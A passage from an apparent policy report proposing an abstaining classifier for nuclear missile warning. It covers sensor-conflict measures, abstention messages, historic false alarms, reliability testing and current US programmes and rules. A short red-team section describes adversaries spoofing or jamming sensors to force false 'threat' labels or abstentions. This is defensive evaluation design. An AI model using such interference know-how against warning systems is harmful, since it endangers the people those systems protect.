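### Testing for unfamiliarity and conflict

The unfamiliarity test in step 3 should have its own threshold, separate from the one for the classifier's confidence. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) compares using both scores, each with its own threshold, to using either score alone, in a network trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The researchers set the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then tested them on handwritten digits. Using both scores worked better in both cases, but the result was still poor. With CIFAR-10, the pair reached only 33.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances the bad inputs a rule accepts against the good ones it rejects.

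*Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead uses one score for every kind of shift, so the classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. That score may be enough for deciding when to abstain, but it would not help officers decide what to check next.

Step 4 has to come before the scores are combined, because common methods of combining them can hide a disagreement. According to *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024), some methods lower the stated uncertainty with every source they add, even if the sources conflict. One attempted fix averages the sources' opinions, so the combined uncertainty of two sources is the harmonic mean of their separate uncertainties. If a satellite reports a missile and a radar reports an aircraft, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, the combined uncertainty is also 0.1, and the combined report looks as certain as either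 sensor did alone. With three or more sources, the result also depends on the order in which the software combines them. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) finds that methods based on Dempster-Shafer theory still often go wrong when sources conflict.

The alternative is to measure conflict directly, as *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) proposes. A simple measure multiplies the gap between two sensors' probabilities by the certainty of each (one minus its uncertainty).

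| Satellite's probability of a missile | Radar's probability of a missile | Radar's uncertainty | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The satellite's uncertainty is 0.1 in both rows. In the top row, the radar contradicts the satellite with low uncertainty. In the bottom row, the radar is noisy, so the classifier needs more data. A contradiction like the one in the top row can also mean that the software has matched reports about two different objects, so it should check the times and positions again before it reports a conflict.

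Step 5 then applies Chow's thresholds, with an allowance for faults that two sensors share.

### Giving a reason

An abstention would carry one of four reasons: unfamiliar input, sensors disagree, possible fault or tampering, or too little data yet.

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares abstaining software with people who suspend judgement. On this account, the strangeness of an outlier, or unfamiliar input, is a positive reason to abstain, while abstaining on an ambiguous input is only a fallback because the evidence supports several answers. Schuster also lists measurement errors and deliberate tricks among the causes of outliers, so an input labelled "unfamiliar" may sometimes be a fault or a spoof that passed step 1.

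Schuster prefers systems that learn to abstain while they learn the labels, because they can show which features made them abstain. Schuster describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues put a smudge on a tenth of the training images and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, although nobody had programmed it to, and a heat map identified the smudge as the cause. When a threshold is added to a finished classifier, the only explanation available for an abstention is that the classifier's confidence was too low.

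This design still uses added checks, because a network can learn when to abstain only from the kinds of confusing cases in its training data, and no training data include a real nuclear attack. Separate checks also give a reason for abstaining, which is the check that the input failed. The unfamiliarity test could identify the measurement furthest from past cases. For example, if the speed were normal but no recorded launch had matched the brightness, it would identify the brightness.

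Reasons taken from a single network's outputs would be much less reliable. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) examined pairs of scores that are supposed to separate uncertainty in the data from gaps in the model's knowledge. In most pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing. The four reasons here instead come from message checks, distance from the training data, comparison between sensors, and the number of sweeps so far. They can still overlap, and when they do, a possible fault should come first because the other checks all depend on the data.

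### What the message should look like

An abstaining classifier needs a separate signal for "cannot tell". Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes a US warning system with sensors around roughly 100 cities and military sites that watched for the flash of a nuclear explosion. Each sensor constantly sent a tone that meant no explosion had happened, and switched to two other tones if it detected one, so silence could not be mistaken for a report of no explosion. An abstaining classifier needs four distinct states: "threat", "no threat", "cannot tell" and "out of service". Downstream software should reject any attempt to store "cannot tell" as a zero or a blank.

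Existing phrases could also make the states hard to tell apart. On 6 June 1980 NORAD assessed "no confidence" in the false displays, and no further alert measures followed. Everyone understood the phrase to mean that the data were wrong, but a team that could not judge an event might use the same words. Hayes quotes a rule that the missile warning center should give regional users a "worst case" scenario and identify any information it knows to be false. Under that rule, an officer could easily pass on "cannot tell" as "threat".

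Warning officers may treat an abstention partly as an all-clear, as some clinicians did when an AI abstained. The message might therefore read "not confirmed, not cleared", followed by the reason for abstaining, each sensor's report and the time of the next check. The screen should probably hide the classifier's best guess, since people judging wildlife photographs did better without seeing a classifier's guess. There is no evidence from warning officers for either choice.

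A classifier's confidence in a label may also fall after it has labeled an event. The old label must not stay on the screen. Regional crews who send a false report already have to send a cancellation immediately and repeat it by voice, and the same procedure could apply to withdrawn labels.

### What follows each reason

| Reason | Ask next | Tell | The abstention expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
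| Too little data yet | The next sensor that should be able to see the object | Duty officers at all command posts | That sensor reports, or should have reported |
| Sensors disagree | A third sensor, or one with a different viewing angle; the crews at both sensor sites | The same officers, by conference call | A further reading settles the conflict, or a fixed deadline passes |
| Unfamiliar input | Launch notices, and analysts who know unusual objects | Duty officers and intelligence staff | Someone identifies the object, or its track rules out a threat |
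| Possible fault or tampering | The sensors, by a path that avoids the suspect equipment | Duty officers and engineers | Another path gives a usable reading; the suspect equipment stays isolated until it passes a test |

The table is a proposal, but parts of it copy existing practice. After the 1980 alarms, the command posts kept special voice circuits open continuously to identify false displays quickly. In regional warning, whoever runs the conference call polls each participant, says "Nothing Heard" for anyone who doesn't respond, and normally tries to reach them on another line. An abstention needs the same kind of acknowledgement, because if nobody reads it, the result is as bad as a missed alarm.

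Deadlines have to be based on the missile's flight time. In Blair's timeline, waiting for radar data before telling anyone could leave the president only two minutes to decide. Duty officers should therefore hear about the abstention immediately, and one named officer should decide by a fixed deadline whether to brief the president that the event is unresolved.

When an abstention expires without an answer, the classifier should not replace it with a label. Chow's rule would eventually produce a label without new evidence as the penalty for delay rose, but that switch would reflect only time pressure, which officers can already see.

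An abstention should not trigger any force movement by itself. Bombers, missile crews and airborne command posts would move only if a named commander ordered it after looking at the direct sensor data. A conference call should not trigger movement either, as one did for the Pacific Command's aircraft in June 1980. An abstention also must not count as evidence for a high-confidence warning, as an unexplained sensor outage reportedly could during the Cold War.

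This rule has a drawback. Hart and Goldwater thought Strategic Air Command was right to start its bombers' engines early, because bombers have very few minutes to escape. A commander might reasonably authorise crews in advance to board their aircraft if a nearby submarine appears to have launched a missile. That would be a human decision about a particular danger, and a government could limit it to steps that a rival is unlikely to see.

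Governments could also tell each other about some abstentions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or if there were signs of interference with those systems. Those cases closely match two of the four reasons for abstaining. The National Security Archive has published a 1976 agreement between the two countries on the messages to use. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a link between the two capitals that can carry ad hoc messages and that staff test every two hours. A reply within ten minutes seems unlikely, and an attacker would lie, so the link is more promising for explaining an aircraft movement afterwards than for determining whether a warning is real.

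### Whether the thresholds should change in a crisis

The case for changing the priors in a crisis is that attacks become more likely, and a classifier that still uses a peacetime prior may dismiss a real one. In the earlier example of two untampered sensors that disagreed, the classifier gave a "no threat" label at the peacetime base rate, but at the crisis base rate the same reports meant an even chance of attack.

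The case against is that calibration would no longer hold, as happened in US air defence in February 2023. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America, NORAD examined high-altitude airspace more closely and adjusted its radar. *NORAD's Aerospace Warning Mission* (Glesby, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who said this might partly explain why it then detected more objects. Fighters shot down three of them within days. The official explanation, cited in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025), was that the objects were not transmitting their positions or communicating with air traffic control. President Biden later said they were most likely private or research balloons. A more sensitive filter had picked up objects that NORAD might previously have ignored, at a time of heightened concern about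 spy balloons. Thresholds set on the old data would have been unreliable for these new detections.

A rival could also exploit a crisis setting by creating a crisis. It is unclear whether that setting should raise or lower the "threat" threshold. The higher base rate of threats in a crisis favors lowering it, but the greater harm of a false alarm can cancel that effect.

In a crisis, the best compromise may be for the classifier to give a "no threat" label only if the evidence is strong enough at the crisis base rate, and a "threat" label only if it is strong enough at the peacetime base rate. It would otherwise abstain. Officers would get more abstentions when they were busiest. In a real attack, the classifier would still output "cannot tell" when two sensors agreed, until somebody had ruled out a shared fault. A government that cannot make that check within a minute or two should think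 hard before adopting this rule.

### Three past inputs

**A corrupted message.** *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, records that not even the directly connected PAVE PAWS radars reported anything on 3 June 1980. NORAD's false messages would fail step 1 because the missiles they reported matched no detection. The system would abstain, give "possible fault or tampering" as the reason and isolate the equipment. Under the proposed rules, the bomber crews would have stayed in place while an officer checked the direct data.

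The sensors must stay in use while engineers look for the fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. At that rate, a half-hour alarm had only about a 0.3% chance of coinciding with a launch, but a week-long fault would probably have overlapped with at least one. If the software abstained on everything during the fault, officers would lose the data they needed to judge a real missile. This fault is also easy to catch in hindsight. The simulated attack of November 1979 might have passed the same check if it had supplied matching detections.

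The Soviet satellite data of September 1983 would pass step 1, because the satellite was working and had detected real bright light. The unfamiliarity test might not flag the data unless the measurements included the sun's angle. There would be no conflict between sensors at first, because the radars could not yet detect anything. With a report from only one sensor, the classifier in the worked example abstains at both base rates, and the reason here would be "too little data yet".

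The classifier must count the five reported launches as one piece of evidence, because the same sunlight could have caused them all. If it multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent, it would calculate that an attack was almost certain. The quickest further check would be a second satellite viewing from a different angle. Hayes notes that the US regional system rates its infrared coverage of an area green only if two sensors can see all of it, which gives the crew such a check before radar is available. If the radars then found nothing when they should have detected missiles, the classifier would change its output to "no threat", or to "sensors disagree" if someone might have jammed the radars.

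The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is the hardest case because the sensors detected a real rocket. Its data would pass step 1, and its speed and path resembled those of a known missile. More working sensors would have confirmed only that a large rocket was in flight. A classifier that treated agreement between sensors as proof of an attack would confidently label the rocket a threat.

To avoid this, the software must compare an attack with a harmless launch as well as with an empty sky. It could then report a large rocket of unknown purpose. Early in the flight the reason would be "too little data yet", because the track might still show that the rocket was heading somewhere harmless. If the track stayed threatening, none of the four reasons would fit, and a fifth, "purpose unknown", would be more accurate. The software need not give this reason often, because officers could quickly dismiss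 most Soviet test launches based on their direction.

Prior notice could settle the question sooner. The STRATCOM instruction has a category for domestic and cooperative research rockets, whose detection it calls "not expected but possible". The Federation of American Scientists describes a 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of long-range missile launches. The START I treaty of 1991 extended this duty to long-range missiles used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. Neither agreement covered Norway's rocket, because it was not a converted long-range missile and Norway was not a party. A warning system could accept notices from any country and match them to tracks by place, time and direction. Someone would have to be responsible for entering the notices, the step that failed in Moscow. The classifier should also keep following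 a rocket that matches a notice, because an attacker could file a false one.

Abstention therefore works better for doubtful data than for doubtful intent. Discussing false launch indications from real objects, GAO wrote that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". US practice already divides the work similarly. Under a Space Operations Command directive (2022), sensor units supply warning data, which NORAD and the missile warning centers turn into threat assessments. A classifier could likewise supply warning data and leave judgements about purpose to people who can read a launch notice or telephone the launching country.

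### Simpler choices

A government might reasonably ask whether it needs any of this.

| Choice | Corrupted message | Satellite-only detection | Research rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining design | Abstains and isolates the equipment | Abstains until another sensor can see | Abstains only if it treats purpose as a separate question |
| Higher alarm threshold, no abstention | No help if the fault comes after the scoring | "No threat", whether or not the attack is real | "Threat" if the evidence is strong enough |
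| Second independent sensor | Helps if officers see its data directly | Usually settles it, after a delay | No help |
| No automated label | Officers compare the sensors | Officers judge, as Petrov did | Officers look for a notice or wait for the track |

Raising the alarm threshold is the simplest option but the worst, because the classifier then labels every event below the threshold "no threat". With a threshold of 0.999, it would give that label to a single-sensor report in a crisis even though there was a 99% chance that the attack was real.

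In the satellite case, a second sensor helps more than any software. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it removes most of the doubt, whether or not it detects a missile. But the two sensors will sometimes disagree, and the system needs a way to report that. It makes more sense to buy the sensor first and then add abstention than to choose between them.

Doing without an automated label is a serious option. Officers would not be swayed by a confident wrong label, and in 1980 they recognised false data within minutes. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the US satellite ground station in Colorado. People could judge that many one at a time, although software would still have to pick the launches out of the background. A government could also add "cannot tell" to the warning teams' confidence scale without building a classifier. Together with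 the data checks in step 1, that would probably provide much of the benefit for strategic warning at little risk. The argument for an automated classifier is stronger in a regional war, when hundreds of missiles may be fired in a day, but crews there have the least time to deal with its abstentions.

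## How it could be tested, and what current programmes require

A government buying such a system would want to know how often it gives false alarms. If the system gives none in n independent harmless events, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with a true rate of 3/n would have only about a 5% chance, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, of giving no false alarms in n events. The earlier estimate for two sensors used the same rule. The last column of the table uses the 1,544 routine display conferences that NORAD held in 1979.

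| False-alarm rate to rule out | Harmless events needed, with no false alarm | Time at the 1979 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 19 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,900 years |

A classifier is likely to pass only if its true false-alarm rate is well below the limit. One with a true rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in three million events, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. If testers allowed a single false alarm, they would need about 4.7 million events to support the same claim.

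### Why a clean test record proves so little

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through this problem for NASA. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one.

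Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve this problem. In one program, removing six bugs reduced the failure rate to less than one input in 1,000. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. A classifier that judged only the events behind NORAD's conferences would qualify, since there were about four a day in 1979. A computer could process three million such events in less than four days, but engineers lack three million different harmless events with known correct labels.

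Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

P = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If a program runs for a year without failure and there is no other evidence of its reliability, it has an even chance of running another year without failure, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running ten more. Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and little from the test. In one example, an observer wants a program that will probably run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe the million-hour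 figure before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict performance only if the test cases are statistically like those in use, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A threat classifier's clean record in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a crisis. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every input, so the count of events handled without failure should restart from zero after retraining.

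Buying a second classifier from another company would help less than one might hope. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Mathematical proof can establish some narrow properties that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a proof that a program produces a certain output only when two modules agree. An engineer might prove that the software never sends a "threat" label without a matching detection from a named sensor. The proof would apply to a formal description of the system that does not include hardware faults such as a failed chip, so it would not rule out errors they cause.

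Numerical targets can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. With large enough archives, testing can verify a target of one false alarm in 10,000 events, but not the one in 100 million that two sensors needed in the earlier worked example.

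### Tests a buyer could run

Each test below measures something different. The pass marks are proposals, and a government would have to adjust them to its own sensors and staff.

| Test | What it measures | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | Wrong labels on new kinds of object | No wrong label in 300 events from any withheld class |
| Archive replay | False alarms and needless abstentions on real events | No "threat" label in 30,000 harmless events, and abstention on at most 5% |
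| Simulated attacks | Misses, abstentions during attacks, and time to a label | No "no threat" label in 3,000 attacks, and abstention on at most 10% after two sensors agree and officers rule out a shared fault |
| Fault injection | Response to broken data | No label that relies on faulty data, for any fault tried |
| Red team | How hard it is to cause a wrong label or an abstention | No false "threat" label from interference with one sensor, and no more forced abstentions than officers can check |
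| Silent running | Behaviour on live data | No "threat" label on a harmless event in a year, and abstention on at most 5% |
| Command-post exercise | What people do after an abstention | No force movement without a commander's order, and officers dismiss at most 5% of abstentions on simulated attacks |

The same version of the classifier, with the same thresholds, has to pass every test. Otherwise a supplier could pass the withheld-class test with a version that abstains on nearly everything and the archive test with one that hardly ever abstains.

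**Withheld classes.** Testers remove one kind of event, such as research rockets or decaying rocket bodies, from all the data used for training and setting thresholds, then test the classifier on those events. They repeat this for other kinds. Each class must pass separately because an average can hide a bad failure, as it did for SCOPE, the reactor-accident system. If the classifier mislabels none of 300 events from a class, testers can be 95% confident that its mislabelling rate for that class is below 1%.

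This test examines networks similar to the one a government will finally use, but not that network itself, which will have learned from all the classes. Networks trained in the same way can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, so testers should train several for each withheld class and report the worst result.

**Archive replay.** Testers feed recorded sensor data through the whole system in the original order and at the original speed, so that the classifier cannot use a radar sweep before it would have arrived. The recordings should be later than the training data and include as many confusing real events as possible, such as training launches whose early track covers North America.

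Five hundred similar events, such as launches of one missile from one test site, provide much less evidence than 500 independent trials, so applying the 3/n rule to them would make the classifier look better than it is. An archive also contains no nuclear attacks, so replaying it cannot measure how often the classifier would miss one.

**Simulated attacks.** For each simulated attack, the tester should record whether the classifier output "threat", "no threat" or "cannot tell", because a miss rate alone can be misleading. Here are two hypothetical classifiers, each tested on 1,000 attacks:

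| Output | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "Threat" | 900 | 990 |
| "Cannot tell" | 98 | 0 |
| "No threat" | 2 | 10 |

Classifier A has a fifth as many misses as classifier B. But if officers wrongly dismissed 10% of A's abstentions, about 12 attacks would go unrecognised, compared with 10 for B. The break-even point is about 8%, which is plausible, since the clinicians whose AI abstained left 11 percentage points more conditions untreated than they did without AI. Deciding whether A is the safer purchase therefore requires testing how officers respond when it abstains.

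The results should also show when each label arrived. If the classifier takes 12 minutes to label an attack correctly, the table counts the label as a success, but the president would have very little time left to act on it.

A real attack might involve a missile, a flight path or a type of jamming that the simulator's programmers never considered, and running more simulated attacks would not fill that gap. A classifier can also learn quirks of the simulator. The networks that Rainey and colleagues trained on simulated radar images were less accurate on real ones. One partial check is to simulate test launches for which real recordings exist. If the classifier does much better on the simulated versions, it would probably also do worse on real attacks than on simulated ones.

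In **fault injection**, engineers corrupt, delay and duplicate messages, disconnect sensors, and remove the markers from test data. One test is to recreate the June 1980 failure by replacing some of the zeros in a message with twos. The developers should not see the full list of faults beforehand, because a fix for one fault can leave the system open to a slightly different one, as NORAD found three days after its first fix. Some trials should include a simulated launch during the fault, to check that the classifier can still recognise a missile from the working sensors.

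A red team is a group that plays the adversary. Its members should know the whole design, including the thresholds, because detectors that withstand uninformed attacks often fail when the attacker knows the design. They should also work within an adversary's physical limits. Editing the digital image after the sensor has recorded it is a fair test of a compromised network, but a team testing the radar should have to build a decoy or a jammer.

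The team attacking the classifier needs two separate goals: making it give a confident false label and making it abstain. A success rate is not very informative for either goal, because a determined adversary will repeat whatever works. The equipment, access and time an attack took are more useful measures. The team should get another attempt after each repair.

In **silent running**, the new classifier receives live data alongside the existing system, but no duty officer sees its output. Analysts later compare its labels with what the events turned out to be. This is the best available test of how often the classifier would interrupt people, and it exposes problems that archives miss, such as a change in a sensor's settings. It is a poor test of rare errors, because if events arrived at the 1979 rate, a year without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about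 one in 500.

In a command-post exercise, officers work a simulated shift under their real procedures, and the classifier abstains on some events. Observers record whom the officers call, how long they take and whether anyone moves forces. Most of the events on which the classifier abstains should turn out to be harmless, as they would in service, because officers who expect an attack in every exercise will be unusually alert.

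A supplier that fails a test will want to try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A classifier exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submitted 20 such versions, each tested on new data, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Reusing the same data would be worse, since developers could adjust each version to the events that the last one got wrong. A buyer should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve some data for a final test.

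### Keeping test data off the live system

Testing a warning system can cause a false alarm. GAO's 1981 report lists five threat assessment conferences that NORAD called, and tests on the live system caused two of them. One followed the simulated attack of November 1979. The other followed the alarm of 6 June 1980, when the faulty component failed again during operational testing.

GAO attributed the 1979 false alarm to NORAD's developing and testing software on the computers used for live missile warning. NORAD then built an off-site facility functionally equivalent to the Cheyenne Mountain system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Engineers could use the facility for stress tests, which overload a system to see how it fails, without risk to the live system. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

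Silent running needs only a one-way connection to the live system. Sensor data can flow to the classifier under test, and the equipment should make it physically impossible for anything to flow back. Fault injection, simulated attacks and exercises need no live connection.

GAO also found a management problem that bears on testing. In 1975, eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared responsibility for NORAD's computer programme, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. An Air Force review in 1977 found that efforts to integrate the separately developed parts had been inadequate. Poor integration could easily undermine an abstaining classifier too. One company's software could correctly output "cannot tell" and another company's display could show it as a blank, even though each product had passed its own tests.

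### What current programmes ask for

The clearest public example of what the Pentagon now wants is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond. DIU wants software that combines satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software would send its output to human operators and directly to automated command-and-control systems.

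| Feature of an abstaining system | DIU's requirement |
|---|---|
| Confidence in each label | Confidence scores, with transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from |
| Calibration of those scores | None |
| A separate "cannot tell" output | None |
| Limits on false alarms or misses | None, though DIU prefers companies that can show large gains in speed and accuracy |
| Speed | Results within 5 seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within 2 |
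| Evidence for testers | Documents that let the government evaluate the models and the training and test data |

A confidence score cannot replace abstention, because an automated system that receives only the score cannot check whether any past cases support it. DIU also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. A well-calibrated classifier would often have low confidence in those conditions, so a company might be rewarded for building one that rarely reports low confidence.

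The speed requirement allows a classifier to abstain. It covers the delay between data and display, and software can display "cannot tell" in two seconds as easily as "threat". It would become a problem only if a company read it as a deadline for choosing a label.

DIU's preference for automated monitoring, retraining and deployment is harder to reconcile with the tests above. If the software retrained itself weekly, a year of silent running would cover about 50 classifiers. A government could still retrain often if it repeated the quick tests, such as archive replay and fault injection, on each version and used silent running to check the process as a whole.

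These are requirements for a prototype, and classified documents may add others. Companies must show their software in an unclassified test environment, where realistic missile signatures are unlikely to be available. But a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without further competition, so the prototype agreement is a good place to require an abstention output and a limit on each kind of error. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the wartime pressure behind the call. Large numbers of missiles and drones have flown over Ukraine and Iran, and operators must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. Wrongly reporting "no threat" in that setting can do as much harm as a false alarm, which is a further reason to measure both.

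In an older programme with a narrower aim, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The software judges how missile-like an object is from features that include its shape, how fast it moves and how high it flies. Removing routine clutter could help officers considerably.

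A drop in false tracks would be a poor measure of success by itself, because software could achieve it by deleting the tracks of real missiles too. Deleting a track is also worse than mislabelling it, because officers cannot question a track they don't see. An abstaining version would delete only tracks it could confidently identify as false and mark the doubtful ones for review. Testers would count both the clutter it removed and the simulated missiles whose tracks it deleted.

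Agahi also describes a proposal to use AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. That is closer to abstention, provided that the software shows officers the suspected fault and does not just discard the sensor's data.

### Which rules bear on abstention

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. It also contains something close to an abstention rule. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

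That rule would apply to an air-defence battery that fires missiles, but not clearly to warning software that only advises people, because the directive covers weapon systems. The rule also concerns engagements, so a classifier could comply with it and still give a confident label to an object unlike any in its training data. The directive's 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), does list jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations among the possible causes of failure.

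The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed of adoption. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* on 24 July.

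The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says that fielded systems should be "robust, steerable, controllable". A classifier that labels unfamiliar objects with false confidence is not robust, so an official could use that wording to require abstention, but the wording doesn't oblige anyone to do so. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a rapid update would compress testing and evaluation. The concern is reasonable for warning software because some of the tests above take weeks, but silent running takes a year or more. A schedule built around quick adoption is likely to cut silent running first.

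Congress has considered firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, summarises. The draft would:

- write the directive's review process into law
- make the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against adaptive adversaries
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
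- ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The repository could be the most useful part for abstention. Designers still depend on conference counts from 1979 and 1980, and they could learn from a modern record of near misses which inputs confuse current systems. They could also use the record for archive replay. The testing duty may be hard to carry out, because the administration has proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, as Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

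Like the proposed ban on AI launch decisions, most existing commitments on nuclear weapons concern who decides. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that addresses the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications and emphasises human control.

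A 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France goes slightly further, calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Warning informs such decisions, so the commitment would rule out a warning system with no people in it, but it would still allow officers to pass on a label from software that cannot report uncertainty.

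| Rule or proposal | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force in 2023, with an update ordered in June 2026 | Testing, and when a weapon must stop or ask its operator |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | In force | Faster adoption, with a general demand for robust systems |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Law | Who decides |
| US-Chinese statement of 2024 | Political commitment | Who decides |
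| US-British-French commitment of 2022 | Political commitment | Who decides, and human involvement in warning |
| UN resolution of 2025 | Non-binding | Mainly who decides |
| Senate draft for fiscal year 2027 | Draft | Who decides, testing and records of near misses |
| AI-informed fail-safe reviews | Proposal | Potentially all of these |

A country could follow every rule about who decides and still have a president choose in seven minutes based on a false label that a classifier assigned with high confidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has left them so little time that they have to.

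The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Initiative warns that reviewers can no longer assume people can adequately test the technology involved.

Reviewers with the right clearances could ask for the figures that DIU's call omits, such as how often a classifier abstains on simulated attacks and what officers then do. They could also check whether "cannot tell" reaches the last screen in the chain unchanged. A government would have good reason to keep the detailed results secret, since an adversary could exploit a list of inputs that force an abstention. It could still publish the test methods and whether the system passed.
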